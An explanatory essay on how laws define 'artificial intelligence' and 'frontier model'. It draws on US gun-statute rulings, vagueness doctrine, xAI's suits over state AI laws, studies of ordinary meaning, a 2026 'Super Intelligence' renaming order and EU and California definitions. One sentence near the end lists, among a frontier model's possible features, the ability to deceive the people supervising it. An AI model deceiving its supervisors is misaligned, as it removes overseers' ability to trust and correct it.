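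He won 6–3. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote for the majority that a "function of the trigger" is the physical movement that sets off the firing mechanism. A bump stock speeds this up, but the trigger must still move and reset for every shot, so each shot requires a separate function. Thomas added that the rifle would not fire "automatically" in any case, because the shooter must keep pushing it forward with just the right pressure. The ATF accepted a similar point about the Ithaca Model 37, a shotgun that keeps firing if the shooter holds the trigger down and works the pump by hand.

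Sotomayor thought the phrase referred to what the shooter does. One pull starts the firing, and steady pressure on the front grip keeps it going. An M16 also needs steady pressure, but on the trigger. The history supports her reading fairly well. The president of the National Rifle Association proposed the words "function of the trigger" at a congressional hearing in 1934 and used them interchangeably with "a single pull of the trigger".

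Thomas replied in a footnote that a court must follow an explicit definition even when it departs from ordinary meaning. This does not fully answer the dissent, because Sotomayor was arguing about the ordinary meaning of the words inside the definition. Congress had defined "machinegun" but not "function" or "trigger", so the dispute moved to those words, for which both sides cited the same dictionary entries from 1933.

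The majority followed the statute's mechanical wording, which probably did not serve the statute's purpose. Alito, who joined the majority, wrote that the Congress of 1934 would almost certainly have seen no material difference between a machine gun and a rifle with a bump stock. The majority reasoned that a law can be useful without going as far as its purpose might suggest, and that this one still covered all traditional machine guns.

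The majority also pointed out that Congress could have defined a machine gun by its rate of fire. That definition would have been closer to the danger, but some people can fire an unmodified rifle about as fast by hooking a finger through a belt loop and using the recoil. A rate-of-fire test would have to specify who is shooting and how, or it might cover nearly every semiautomatic rifle.

### Weapon kits

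Nine months later, in *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025), the Supreme Court read another gun law more broadly. The case concerned kits of parts from which people can build a gun at home. The Gun Control Act of 1968 requires sellers of a "firearm" to hold a licence, keep records and check buyers' backgrounds, and requires manufacturers to add a serial number. The Act defines a firearm as any weapon that uses an explosive to fire a projectile, is designed to do so, or "may readily be converted" to do so. The definition also covers the frame or receiver of such a weapon, which houses the firing mechanism.

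Some companies argued that a box of parts is not a weapon and sold their kits without serial numbers or background checks. Police forces and other agencies asked the federal government to trace about 1,600 home-made guns of this kind in 2017 and more than 19,000 in 2021. In 2022 the ATF issued a rule that applied the act to some kits and unfinished frames. Manufacturers and gun owners sued before the rule took effect, claiming that the act covers no kits.

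They lost 7–2. Justice Neil Gorsuch, writing for the majority, described a kit called "Buy Build Shoot", which someone who had never seen the kit before used to build a working pistol in 21 minutes with common tools. Because the act does not define "weapon", the majority looked to ordinary usage. "Weapon" is what linguists call an artifact noun, a word for a thing that people make, and speakers often use such nouns for unfinished things with an obvious purpose. A novelist may ask a friend to read "my novel" before finishing it, and someone may talk about the table they bought at IKEA before assembling it.

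The rest of the definition supported this reading. Congress had expressly included starter guns, which fire blanks at races and take just under an hour to convert to live ammunition. If a starter gun is a weapon that "may readily be converted", a kit that takes 21 minutes should be one too.

Thomas, now in dissent, objected that casual speech is a poor guide to a statute, since Congress drafts more carefully than people talk. He also noted that the words about conversion apply to weapons but not to frames and receivers. He feared that, under the majority's logic, owners of the AR-15, the most popular semiautomatic rifle in America, might turn out to possess unfinished machine guns. The law on machine guns also covers their receivers, and people can convert an AR-15 to fire automatically with cheap bits of metal. Gorsuch answered that the two acts differ in wording and purpose, and that the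 government had disclaimed any such reading. The Independent Institute, a think tank, adds that the Court had never used the term "artifact noun" before and that courts normally read criminal statutes narrowly.

Here the Court adopted the common understanding, which served the act's purpose. Otherwise a seller could have avoided every duty by leaving the last few minutes of work to the buyer. But it is now hard to tell when a kit is too incomplete to count as a weapon. Gorsuch compared the problem to taking grains from a heap of sand until it is no longer a heap, and he did not say where the line falls.

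The wording of the two acts explains much of the difference between the results in the gun cases. The 1934 act specifies a mechanism, while the 1968 act applies according to what a thing is for and what it could easily become. A change of judges does not explain the difference, because Roberts, Gorsuch, Brett Kavanaugh and Amy Coney Barrett were in the majority in both cases. In *VanDerStok*, it also helped that the ATF had regulated some unfinished frames for decades. The Court treated that practice as evidence of what the law means, although it had ruled in *Loper Bright* (2024) that judges must interpret statutes for themselves.

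A compute threshold resembles the older act. If a statute covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, its wording gives a judge no basis for including an equally capable model trained with a tenth as many operations.

### Fair notice

Unclear boundaries matter most when a law carries penalties. The US Constitution's guarantee of due process requires that people have fair notice of what a law forbids. Courts can strike down a law as "void for vagueness" if ordinary people cannot tell what it prohibits, or if it is so loose that officials can enforce it largely as they like. Under the related rule of lenity, a court sides with the defendant if a criminal statute is still ambiguous after every other tool of interpretation has been used. The appeals court in *Cargill* relied on lenity, but the Supreme Court found the text clear and did not need it.

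In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a definition based on risk after several attempts to give it a consistent meaning. A federal law lengthened prison sentences for people with earlier convictions for a "violent felony", which included any crime that "presents a serious potential risk of physical injury to another". Judges had to imagine a typical instance of each crime and guess how risky it was. The Court added that laws may apply a risk standard to someone's actual conduct. By analogy, a penalty based on the risk from a typical model of some kind would be more open to challenge than one based on how a particular model performed.

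Courts allow more vagueness in business regulation, because companies can study the rules in advance and ask the regulator about them. Sotomayor made this point in *VanDerStok*, noting that a manufacturer unsure about a product can send it to the ATF for a decision. Kavanaugh was more worried about people who act in good faith, since violations can lead to prison. He was reassured that most of the relevant penalties apply only to someone who acts "willfully", meaning they know the conduct is illegal. The background check requirement is different, because the government needs to prove only that a seller knew the facts. Even there, Kavanaugh thought a prosecution of someone unaware of the law might well fail for lack of fair notice.

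Fair notice therefore favours explicit criteria. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* reproduces the two definitions of "dual-use foundation model" in President Biden's 2023 order on AI. One covered models that had, or could easily be modified to have, "high levels of performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to security". The other, a stopgap until the Commerce Department wrote its own technical conditions, applied above 10^26 operations. A developer can check the second with arithmetic but has to guess how an official would apply the first. A published capability test with a passing score would also give notice.

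American courts do not yet seem to have decided a case that depended on a statute's definition of AI. The closest case is *X.AI v. Bonta*, in which Elon Musk's company xAI asked a federal court to suspend California's Assembly Bill 2013. The law, in force since January 2026, requires developers of publicly available generative AI to post a summary of the datasets they used, including the number of "data points". xAI argued, among other things, that the law is unconstitutionally vague because it defines neither "dataset" nor "data point".

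Judge Jesus Bernal refused xAI's request in March 2026. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) quotes the order at length. Bernal observed that xAI used "dataset" with ease throughout its own complaint and had not alleged that the industry finds the word ambiguous. The company asked whether the law covers systems that a developer licenses from someone else, but did not allege that it licenses any. The bill refers to "training" data in some places and data used in "development" in others, and Bernal wanted evidence of how the industry uses those terms before deciding whether they differ.

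The ruling is only preliminary. As PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) explains, xAI had to show that it was likely to win, and it can try again with more evidence. xAI has also appealed to the Ninth Circuit, where Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (July 2026) supports California. In Colorado, xAI is challenging a law on discrimination by AI systems. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reports that a magistrate judge paused enforcement in April until the court rules on xAI's request to block the law.

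Bernal's reasoning suggests that a company will struggle to call a word vague if its own staff use it every day. Most vagueness challenges to "parameter" or "training run" would probably fail for this reason. The same argument might be used against a company that advertises its "frontier models", but the company could respond that the industry agrees on what a dataset is but not on what a frontier model is.

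### Predictable wording and devices that escape

Defenders of technical readings value predictability. Before 2018, someone who bought a bump stock could read the statute, see how the trigger worked and find ATF letters confirming that the purchase was legal. If a court stretches a definition to serve the law's purpose, people who checked the law this carefully can become criminals. Judges may also misjudge that purpose, because legislators often settle for a narrower rule than some of them wanted. A reading broad enough to cover every substitute for the regulated technology may also cover ordinary phones, as *Duguid* illustrates.

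Critics answer that manufacturers use a technical definition as a guide to designing products that fall just outside it. Sotomayor quotes a bump-stock seller whose website called its products "the closest you can get to full auto and still be legal". Inventors have also attached a motorised fishing reel to a rifle's trigger, which an appeals court held in 2003 made the rifle a machine gun. Another design, the "forced reset" trigger, pushes itself back against the shooter's finger after every shot. In *Cargill*, Cargill's own lawyer put such triggers among the "harder cases".

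That concession weakens the argument from predictability, as does the earlier split among appeals courts over the technical wording in both *Duguid* and *Cargill*. The *Cargill* majority used six diagrams and an animation to explain wording it considered clear. Technical words are more predictable for devices the drafter had in mind than for later inventions.

Alito's remedy was for Congress to amend the law, which he suggested it might already have done if the ATF had not stepped in. But members of Congress had introduced bills against bump stocks within days of the Las Vegas shooting, months before the agency acted, and none had passed when the Court ruled more than six years later. A legislature that expects to be this slow has good reason to cover substitutes in the original text, as Congress did in 1968 with "may readily be converted", though it must then accept some uncertainty about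 how far those words go.

European judges rely more openly on a law's purpose. In a 2017 case brought by a Barcelona taxi drivers' association, Uber argued that it merely ran an electronic service connecting drivers with passengers, a kind of service that EU law protects from many national licensing rules. The Court of Justice of the European Union looked at what Uber did, including its influence over fares and drivers' working conditions, and held that it provided a transport service. The EU's AI Act gives part of the problem of substitutes to the European Commission, which can designate a model that falls below the act's compute threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of models above it.

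## What a name leads readers to expect

To find a word's ordinary meaning, American judges usually consult dictionaries, examples of usage and their own sense of English. They rarely ask ordinary speakers. *Testing Textualism's "Ordinary Meaning"* (2022) describes how legal scholars have started to ask them, partly to check whether judges got particular cases right. These experiments are also useful to drafters, who have to guess how people will understand a label before any court interprets it.

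### Is an airplane a vehicle?

*Testing Ordinary Meaning* (Tobia 2020) compares three ways of deciding what a word covers: asking people, reading a dictionary, and searching a corpus (a large database of texts). Lawyers who use a corpus look at how writers most often use the disputed word and which other words appear near it.

Tobia began with "no vehicles in the park", a rule that legal theorists have long argued about. He split 206 people into three groups and asked each which of ten things were vehicles. The first group answered with no definition or data to work from. The second used a dictionary definition, "a means of carrying or transporting something". The third used corpus data, such as a list of words that often appear near "vehicle" (electric, motor, driver). For the dictionary and corpus groups, Tobia replaced "vehicle" with the made-up word "ailac" so that they could not rely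 on what they already knew about vehicles.

The dictionary group mostly agreed with the people who answered without a dictionary or corpus. The corpus group left out several things that most people call vehicles, including bicycles, airplanes and golf carts, and only half of them included a bus. They did so because writers who use the word "vehicle" nearly always mean a car, while someone writing about an airplane calls it an airplane. In some modern corpora no writer calls an airplane a vehicle, but most people say it is one if asked.

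In another experiment, Tobia tested 25 things on 96 American judges, 232 law students and 201 lay people. He had invited about 700 judges, so those who took part may not be typical. This time the dictionary misled people too, often by leading them to count too many things as vehicles, such as roller skates. The judges and students answered much as the lay people did, and the dictionary and corpus data misled them similarly. All three groups were divided over whether a canoe is a vehicle. Tobia then repeated the test on 2,835 people with ten words, including "weapon", "labor" and "furniture", and again found large differences between the methods.

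Overall, Tobia estimates that someone relying on a dictionary or a corpus alone would disagree with ordinary speakers in 20–35% of cases. On the hardest items, 80–100% of the people using one of these sources disagreed with ordinary speakers. Real judges probably go wrong less often than this, since they know what "vehicle" means and seldom rely on one source. But courts tend to see the hard items, because people rarely sue over clear ones, such as whether a car is a vehicle.

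A smaller experiment helps explain the pattern. Tobia asked 82 people to rate how far each of the original ten things was "technically" a vehicle and how far it was a "prototypical" one, then compared these ratings with the share of people in each group of the first experiment who had said yes. The corpus group's answers correlated strongly with the prototypical ratings (0.93). The answers of people who had simply said what they thought correlated more strongly with the technical ratings (0.99) than with the prototypical ones (0.72). These correlations are based on only ten items, but the gap between the last two is large.

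People therefore seem to apply a broad standard when asked whether something counts, even though they first think of a narrower set of examples. This makes "the popular meaning" of a legal label ambiguous. Someone who hears about a law on "frontier models" may think of the newest chatbot but, if asked, agree that a two-year-old model or a specialised one also counts. Context can favour either standard. Tobia notes that a ban on "any and all vehicles" plausibly covers bicycles, while a ban on "cars, trucks, and other vehicles" may not.

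### Readers who know they are reading a law

Tobia's participants judged words without the context of a statute. In *Ordinary Meaning and Ordinary People*, Kevin Tobia, Brian Slocum and Victoria Nourse studied how lay people interpret words they know come from a legal text. Across five studies with more than 4,000 participants, they found that people regularly expect such words to have technical legal meanings.

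The article uses this result to argue against textualists, who hold that judges should follow what a law's words communicate to the public. Textualists argue that reading words in their ordinary sense gives people fair notice of the law. But if the public expects a special legal sense, a judge who applies the everyday one may surprise the people the method is supposed to protect.

The finding is mildly reassuring for drafters. Someone who sees "frontier model" in SB 53 will probably suspect that the phrase is defined and look for the definition. A misleading label is more dangerous in news reports, speeches and official forms, where readers have no reason to expect a special meaning and often have no definition to check.

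### Different words for the same software

Two older studies suggest that labels for AI are especially likely to cause such trouble. In 2020, P. M. Krafft and colleagues surveyed AI researchers and reviewed policy documents to see how each defined AI. The surveyed researchers preferred definitions based on what a system technically does, whereas the policy documents tended to compare systems with human thinking or behaviour. Technical definitions include more of the software already in use, while comparisons with humans better fit hypothetical future systems. Krafft and colleagues therefore worried that policymakers who rely on such comparisons would neglect harms from existing systems.

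In 2022, Markus Langer and colleagues tested whether the name given to software affects how people see it. In two experiments with about 1,000 lay people in total, they described software that makes or supports decisions, calling it either "artificial intelligence", an "algorithm", a "computer program" or something else. The term changed how complex people thought the software was and how much they trusted it.

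Both studies predate ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. The Pew survey described earlier found that Americans now most often think of chatbots first when they hear "AI", so the associations found in the two studies have probably changed. The experiments by Langer and colleagues still give good reason to expect that renaming a technology can change people's opinions of it, even when the description they read stays the same.

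### A new name for an old definition

President Trump's Executive Order 14434, signed on 29 September 2026, tried to use this effect. According to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, he had told the UN General Assembly a week earlier that the word "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake". The White House argued that "Super Intelligence" better conveys what current systems can do. The Hindustan Times, which printed the full order, describes the new name as an attempt to improve the technology's public image and cites a poll in which 71% of respondents wanted stricter guardrails on AI.

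The order describes the technology in two ways that do not match. Its opening section describes "today's frontier systems" as doing much more than imitating parts of human intelligence, but its definition section keeps the far broader coverage that "artificial intelligence" already had in federal law. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”*, a legal analysis, adds that the change of name may have side effects if agencies use the new term in guidance and purchasing documents while state laws and industry standards keep the old one.

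Trump gave the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days, until 28 November 2026, to propose a statutory definition reflecting the capabilities in the order's opening section. A proposal that took this literally would probably cover advanced systems but not spam filters, which would bring the legal definition somewhat closer to what the label suggests. Kratsios also had to assess whether the new definition should replace the current one. The order required him to send the proposal to the president but did not require anyone to publish it.

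Few people outside the agencies have taken up the name. IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* cites a Washington Post analysis that found the name in only about one in 12 online posts about AI by Republican politicians since the order. During panel discussions at the Federal Reserve, speakers said "AI" 141 times and "SI" or "super intelligence" 25 times.

### The Census Bureau's question

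Agencies had less choice. Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau invites about 200,000 businesses to take its Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which includes a question about AI. The software developer Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, traced how its wording changed. From 19 October 2026, the bureau asked whether any part of a business had used "Super Intelligence or SI" in the last two weeks, with a note in brackets giving "Artificial Intelligence or AI" as the former name. IBTimes UK gives the national results just before and after the change:

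| Answer | Last survey with the old name | First survey with the new name |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 24.6% | 24.2% |
| No | 65.8% | 61.9% |
| Do not know | 9.6% | 13.9% |

The fall in "yes" answers means little. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a consultant's analysis of the bureau's data, lists 24 surveys before the change. Across those surveys, the share of "yes" answers rose from 17.3% to 24.6% but fell five times along the way, once by 1.4 points. In the second survey with the new name, it was 25.0%, higher than in any earlier survey.

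The share of businesses answering "do not know" rose by 4.3 points, and almost all of that rise came from a fall in "no" answers. One would expect this if some businesses were sure that they did not use AI but unsure about something called Super Intelligence. If the name caused this, it confused people even though the old name was right beside it, whereas a reader of a statute may have to look several pages away for the definition.

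But the figures do not show that the name caused the rise. According to the Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology* (2026), each survey goes to a different sixth of a yearly sample of about 1.2 million businesses, so the businesses that answered the new question had not just answered the old one. Chance differences between the two groups are probably too small to explain the whole rise, because the groups are large and the bureau makes them similar in industry, location and payroll. About a tenth of the invited businesses responded during one 12-week period in 2023 and 2024. At that rate, each survey would get roughly 20,000 answers, and chance would seldom change the result by more than a percentage point.

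A change in how the bureau contacts businesses is harder to rule out. The bureau sends each business its first invitation by letter or email, then sends later ones every 12 weeks by email only. According to its schedule, the current year's sample should have started on 27 July 2026 and the second round of invitations on 19 October, the same day as the new wording. A letter and an email may reach different people in a company, some of whom will know less about its software. The switch to email happens every year, so the bureau could check whether "do not know" answers rose at the same point in earlier samples.

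The examples in the question may also have caused the rise. In late 2025 they were technical terms, such as machine learning and voice recognition. The new version lists uses instead, with phrases such as "SI-powered data analysis" and "generative SI". If the bureau changed the name and the examples together, readers cannot tell from the results how much each change mattered. The bureau has not publicly explained the rise.

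The bureau could have settled the matter by sending the old wording to a random half of the businesses in one survey and the new wording to the other half. Both halves would have received the same kind of invitation at the same time, so a clear difference in their answers could only have come from the wording. To isolate the effect of the name, the bureau would also have had to use the same examples in both versions.

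An earlier revision of the survey changed the share of businesses answering "yes" much more. Until the autumn of 2025, the bureau asked whether a business used AI "in producing goods or services". From 17 November 2025 it asked about use in "any of its business functions", which also covers activities such as accounting and marketing. According to Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026), the new wording raised measured use from about 10% to about 18%. Willison reports that the figure for companies with at least 250 employees rose from around 12% in September 2025 to around 30% by February 2026.

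This comparison is also flawed, because the bureau had collected no data for six weeks during a government shutdown and the revision coincided with a second round of invitations. But a company that used AI only for its accounts would have correctly answered "no" to the old question and "yes" to the new one, so a large increase was to be expected. The 2025 revision changed which activities counted, much as a legislature does when it amends a definition, whereas the 2026 revision was meant to change only the name, so any effect of the name on the answers was a measurement error.

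### Testing a label before enactment

A legislature could run the experiment that the Census Bureau did not. *Triangulating Ordinary Meaning* (Tobia, Egbert and Lee, 2023) proposes that judges in some cases combine traditional tools such as dictionaries with corpus data and survey experiments. Thomas Lee had been a leading advocate of corpus methods, and Tobia's earlier article is largely a critique of them. A drafter can use the same combination and, unlike a judge, can still change the word.

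Survey designers often begin by interviewing a few people about what a term means to them and how they reached their answers. For a law on AI models, the interviewees should include members of the public and staff at small developers, who may have to decide without a lawyer whether the law applies to them. The interviews would show which misunderstandings the survey should test for.

The drafter could then randomly assign a larger sample of people to different labels, such as "frontier model", "covered model" and "high-compute model". Everyone would read the same short descriptions of about 20 systems and say whether their label covers each one, or answer "do not know". The list should include some easy cases but mostly hard ones, such as a huge model that newer rivals have overtaken, a small model that is very good at breaking into computers, and a chatbot built on another company's model.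 With 400 people per label, a ten-point difference between two labels on a given system would be unlikely to be due to chance. Following Tobia, the drafter should also ask which systems are typical examples, since yes-or-no answers tend to reveal only the broad meaning.

A further group could read the proposed legal definition attached to a made-up word, as in the "ailac" experiments, while another reads it with the real label. Differences between their answers would show how much the label still influences readers who have the definition in front of them. If both groups make the same mistakes, the definition is unclear and a new label will not help.

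The drafter can then compare the answers with what the law would actually cover. The direction of the errors matters, because a developer who wrongly thinks its model is exempt may break the law, while a customer who wrongly thinks a product is covered may trust it too much. If the answers to "covered model" are scattered or mostly "do not know", that could count in the term's favour, because people who realise they don't know what a term means are more likely to look it up. A label that makes most people confident of the same wrong answer is worse. "Super Intelligence" might well do this if the test included a spam filter.

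## Stating what kind of AI model is covered

Testing can help a drafter avoid a bad label, but the label chosen still needs a definition. Most definitions first name a kind of thing, such as an AI system or a general-purpose model, and then set how large or dangerous it must be to be covered. Anything not of that kind is exempt, however large or dangerous it is.

### What counts as AI

US federal law has defined artificial intelligence since January 2021, in the *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative* chapter of the U.S. Code (15 U.S.C. 9401(3)). It defines AI as a machine-based system that can, for objectives humans define, make predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments. Under the same definition, AI systems perceive environments, turn those perceptions into models through automated analysis, and use the models to work out options for information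 or action.

It is unclear whether the second sentence sets requirements or only describes how such systems usually work. A thermostat decides when to switch on the heating, which influences a real environment, and a person chose the temperature it aims for. It is therefore AI under the first sentence alone. But it builds no model of anything, so it is not AI if the second sentence is also a requirement. A court would probably read the two sentences together, if only to avoid treating thermostats as AI.

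The first sentence closely follows a definition that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, adopted in 2019. The OECD's 2023 revision allows objectives to be "explicit or implicit", because a system can pick up goals that nobody wrote down. It also adds "content" to the list of outputs, which better describes what chatbots and image generators produce. The federal definition still has the older wording, but this probably makes little difference for chatbots, since a language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text.

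The definition of an AI system in Article 3(1) of the EU's AI Act largely copies the OECD's newer wording. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system*, published in February 2025 and finalised that July, splits this definition into seven elements. An AI system is machine-based, has some autonomy, may adapt after deployment, has objectives, infers from its input how to generate outputs, produces outputs such as predictions or content, and can influence its surroundings through those outputs. The word "may" makes adaptiveness optional. Most ordinary software would meet the remaining elements except inference, so whether software counts as an AI system depends almost entirely on what "infers" means.

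According to the guidelines, a system infers if its makers used machine learning, or if it reasons from knowledge that experts have encoded. It does not infer if it merely carries out rules that people wrote. These statements are hard to reconcile, because the guidelines count as AI an early medical expert system that reached its diagnoses by applying rules doctors had supplied. *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (Data Protection Report, 2025), a legal blog post, finds no obvious logic in which examples fall inside and outside the definition. *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (Irish Council for Civil Liberties, 2025) criticises the guidelines just as bluntly.

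### From systems to general-purpose models

A model is usually one component of a system. A chatbot service combines a model with an interface and often filters. The AI Act defines 70 terms in its main list, but not "AI model". California's SB 53 does define the term, but its definition, in the AGORA text, begins with a machine-based system that varies in autonomy and can infer, which is roughly how the OECD describes a system.

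The EU added its category of general-purpose models late. Lenhart, Adams and colleagues recount in a collection of AI definitions from Aspen Digital that the Commission's 2021 proposal sorted AI systems by their intended purpose. ChatGPT appeared the next year and had no single purpose, so negotiators argued until the last minute about how to fit such models in.

The resulting definition, Article 3(63), covers a model that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many different products. It also mentions training on large amounts of data with self-supervision, where the correct answers come from the data itself (the next word of a text, for instance), but the word "including" makes this an example rather than a requirement. The definition excludes models that developers use only for research or prototyping before release.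 The marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the EU changed neither Article 3(1) nor Article 3(63) when it amended the act in July 2026.

California's definition of a "foundation model" looks similar to the EU's, but it depends partly on how the developer made the model. Two of the three features that the law firm DLA Piper (2025) lists are broad training data and a design aimed at generality. The EU definition depends on what the model can do. If a developer aims for a general model and gets one that does everything badly, it may still be a foundation model in California, but it would not meet the EU definition, which requires competence. A model designed for one task that turns out to be good at many could be general-purpose in the EU but fall outside California's definition.

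| Definition | Features it requires | Features it only mentions |
|---|---|---|
| US "artificial intelligence" | Machine-based; human-defined objectives; predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence an environment | Perceiving, modelling and forming options (though a court might require these) |
| OECD "AI system" (2023) | Machine-based; explicit or implicit objectives; inference; outputs that can influence an environment | Differing levels of autonomy and adaptiveness; particular kinds of output |
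| EU "AI system" | The same as the OECD's, plus some autonomy | Adaptiveness; particular kinds of output |
| EU "general-purpose AI model" | Significant generality; competence at many distinct tasks; can go into many products | Large-scale self-supervised training; the way it reaches the market |
| California "foundation model" | Broad training data; design for generality; adaptability to many tasks | None |

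An analysis of SB 53 for the California Legislature treats "foundation" and "frontier" models as the same thing, which blurs the difference between a model's kind and its size. Under the statute, a foundation model can be small and weak, and it counts as a frontier model only if it exceeds the compute threshold.

### How the EU put a number on generality

A developer cannot easily check whether its model displays "significant generality". Because the European Commission thought it infeasible to list the tasks that a general-purpose model must perform, its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (July 2025) offered an "indicative criterion" instead. A model probably qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, as text or speech, or turn text into images or video. The Commission singled out language because a model can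 use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason.

The number comes from one of the act's recitals, the explanatory passages before its articles. Under this recital, a model counts as general if it has at least a billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and its developer trained it on a large amount of data with self-supervision. For many language models, training compute is roughly 6 × P × D, where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in the training data. Training compute therefore combines the model's size and the amount of data in a single number.

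The Commission estimated the compute behind eight widely used models with very roughly a billion parameters each. Two of them show how loosely size and compute are connected:

- 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens give about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, which is below the line.
- 600 million parameters and 36 trillion tokens give about 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, which is above it.

A test based on parameters alone would have classified these two the other way round. Neither test measures generality, and the guidelines call compute an imperfect proxy for it.

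The Commission had first proposed 10^22. It raised the figure after deciding that its example models below 10^23 were unrepresentative, because academics and non-profits had trained them purely for research. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the two versions, notes that the Commission also weakened the criterion's legal effect. The draft would have presumed that a model above the threshold was general-purpose unless its provider showed otherwise, while the final text treats exceeding the threshold only as an indication that a model is general-purpose.

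There are exceptions both above and below the threshold. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP that only transcribes speech generates text and is well over the threshold, but it is not general-purpose because it does only one job. A model below the threshold is general-purpose if it competently performs a wide range of tasks. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes the criterion as "not an absolute rule", and the guidelines do not bind the courts. According to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), the threshold was still 10^23 FLOP in July 2026.

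A company with an unusual model must still interpret the words of the act. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) criticizes the lack of a definition of "significant generality". In the Aspen Digital collection, Stan Adams of the Wikimedia Foundation points out that the Commission did not explain "competently" either, and doubts that competence belongs in the definition, since incompetence among humans is often a reason to regulate.

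### A minimal definition of "frontier AI model"

None of these definitions specifies what puts a model at the frontier. The min-max method is one way to find out. The relevant speakers are people who write and apply AI policy in English, and the cases are individual models, not companies or products. Because lawmakers use several labels for roughly the same class of models, the survey has to include near-synonyms such as "dual-use foundation model". The following findings come from the texts collected in *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* and from SB 53.

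| Usage | Must be general-purpose? | Compared with other models? | Must have dangerous abilities? | Test of size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's 2023 order, main definition | Yes | No | Yes | At least tens of billions of parameters |
| Biden's 2023 order, interim definition | No | No | No | Compute, with a lower line for models trained mainly on biological sequences |
| California's vetoed SB 1047, May 2024 version | No | Yes, with large models of 2024 | No | Compute, as an alternative to the comparison |
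| EU "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk" | Yes | Yes, with the most advanced models | No | Compute creates a presumption |
| SB 53 | Yes | No | No | Compute |

No feature appears in every row. Taken literally, the rows share only the idea of an AI model that scores highly on something, which is too vague to be very useful, like defining democracy as "rule by the people".

One way to improve the definition is to treat compute and parameters as ways of measuring a frontier model instead of as part of what the term means. Hardly anyone thinks a model is at the frontier *because* its training took many operations. Lawmakers count operations because they expect the count to identify the most capable models, and California asks officials to review its threshold so that it continues to identify them.

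The other decision is whether to cover only general-purpose models. Two of the definitions do not mention generality, but their main compute thresholds are so high that mostly general-purpose models were likely to cross them. The lower threshold for biological models is an exception, since it deliberately includes specialised ones. Executive Order 14409 may be another, because a specialised model could do well on a test of cyber skills. An analyst can set these cases aside under a separate idea, "dangerous specialised model", but somebody worried about biological weapons might reasonably disagree with doing so.

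With both decisions made, a frontier AI model can be defined, roughly and at a minimum, as a general-purpose AI model that is, or was when its training ended, among the most capable in existence.

The ideal type also includes every other feature that the usages support. Its developer trained it from scratch on broad data, at greater expense than any earlier model. It outperforms other models at every task. It has abilities that nobody predicted and that testers may not find until long after training. It could help a novice obtain a biological weapon, break into well-defended computers and deceive the people supervising it. The usages directly contradict each other on only one point, whether a model stops being a frontier model when others overtake it. Describing the model on the day its training ends avoids this problem. Probably no actual model has had all these features, but they give researchers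 a fixed description for comparing two candidates.

People still disagree about how close to the best a model must be, whether it can lose its status, and whether danger is part of the meaning. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) provides a good reason to leave danger out. It compares definitions of systemic risk across fields such as finance and nuclear safety, much as the min-max method would, and finds four common themes: the scale of the harm, damage to a group beyond the sum of individual losses, possible irreversibility, and complex interactions that let failures spread. None of these requires an advanced model. The paper criticises the AI Act for limiting systemic risk to dangers specific to the most advanced models, since much weaker ones can also cause large-scale discrimination, for example.

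Sartori's advice also applies here. If frontier models are dangerous by definition, researchers cannot investigate whether models at the frontier are more dangerous than others.

### Four test cases

The table below applies the definitions to four kinds of software. Several of the answers are judgements on which lawyers could differ.

| Case | US "AI" | EU "AI system" | EU general-purpose model | California foundation model | Minimal "frontier" |
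|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | Probably | No, according to the guidelines | No | No | No |
| Chess engine with hand-written rules | Unclear | No, according to the guidelines | No | No | No |
| Large weather model trained on past weather | Yes | Probably | No | Probably not | No |
| Small language model that imitates a large one | Yes | Yes, once part of a system | Yes, if it is general enough | Probably | Only if it is close to the best |

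**Linear regression** fits a straight line to data, for instance to predict a house's price from its floor area. A computer derives the model automatically and uses it to make predictions, so linear regression seems to meet even the strict reading of the US definition. The European Commission's guidelines exclude regression from the EU definition on the ground that it does not go beyond "basic data processing". But the guidelines also describe basic data processing as following fixed rules without any learning, and a regression learns its line from the data.

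The guidelines also suggest that long-established use is a sign of basic data processing, but a method's age is a poor guide to the harm it can do. Banks have long used logistic regression to decide who gets a loan, and the AI Act lists assessing people's creditworthiness among its high-risk uses. If the exclusion for basic data processing covers logistic regression, a bank could avoid the rules by keeping its old method, even if a newer one would treat applicants no worse. The exclusion may be narrower than that, because the passage is mainly about speeding up mathematical optimisation.

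A traditional **chess engine** looks several moves ahead and scores the resulting positions with rules that programmers wrote. The guidelines exclude it as a "classical heuristic", although elsewhere they list search methods among the techniques that make a system AI. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, worked largely this way, and many people would call it AI. An engine that learned from millions of its own games is an AI system under the guidelines' account of machine learning. But it is not a general-purpose model, even with 10^24 FLOP of training, because it only plays chess.

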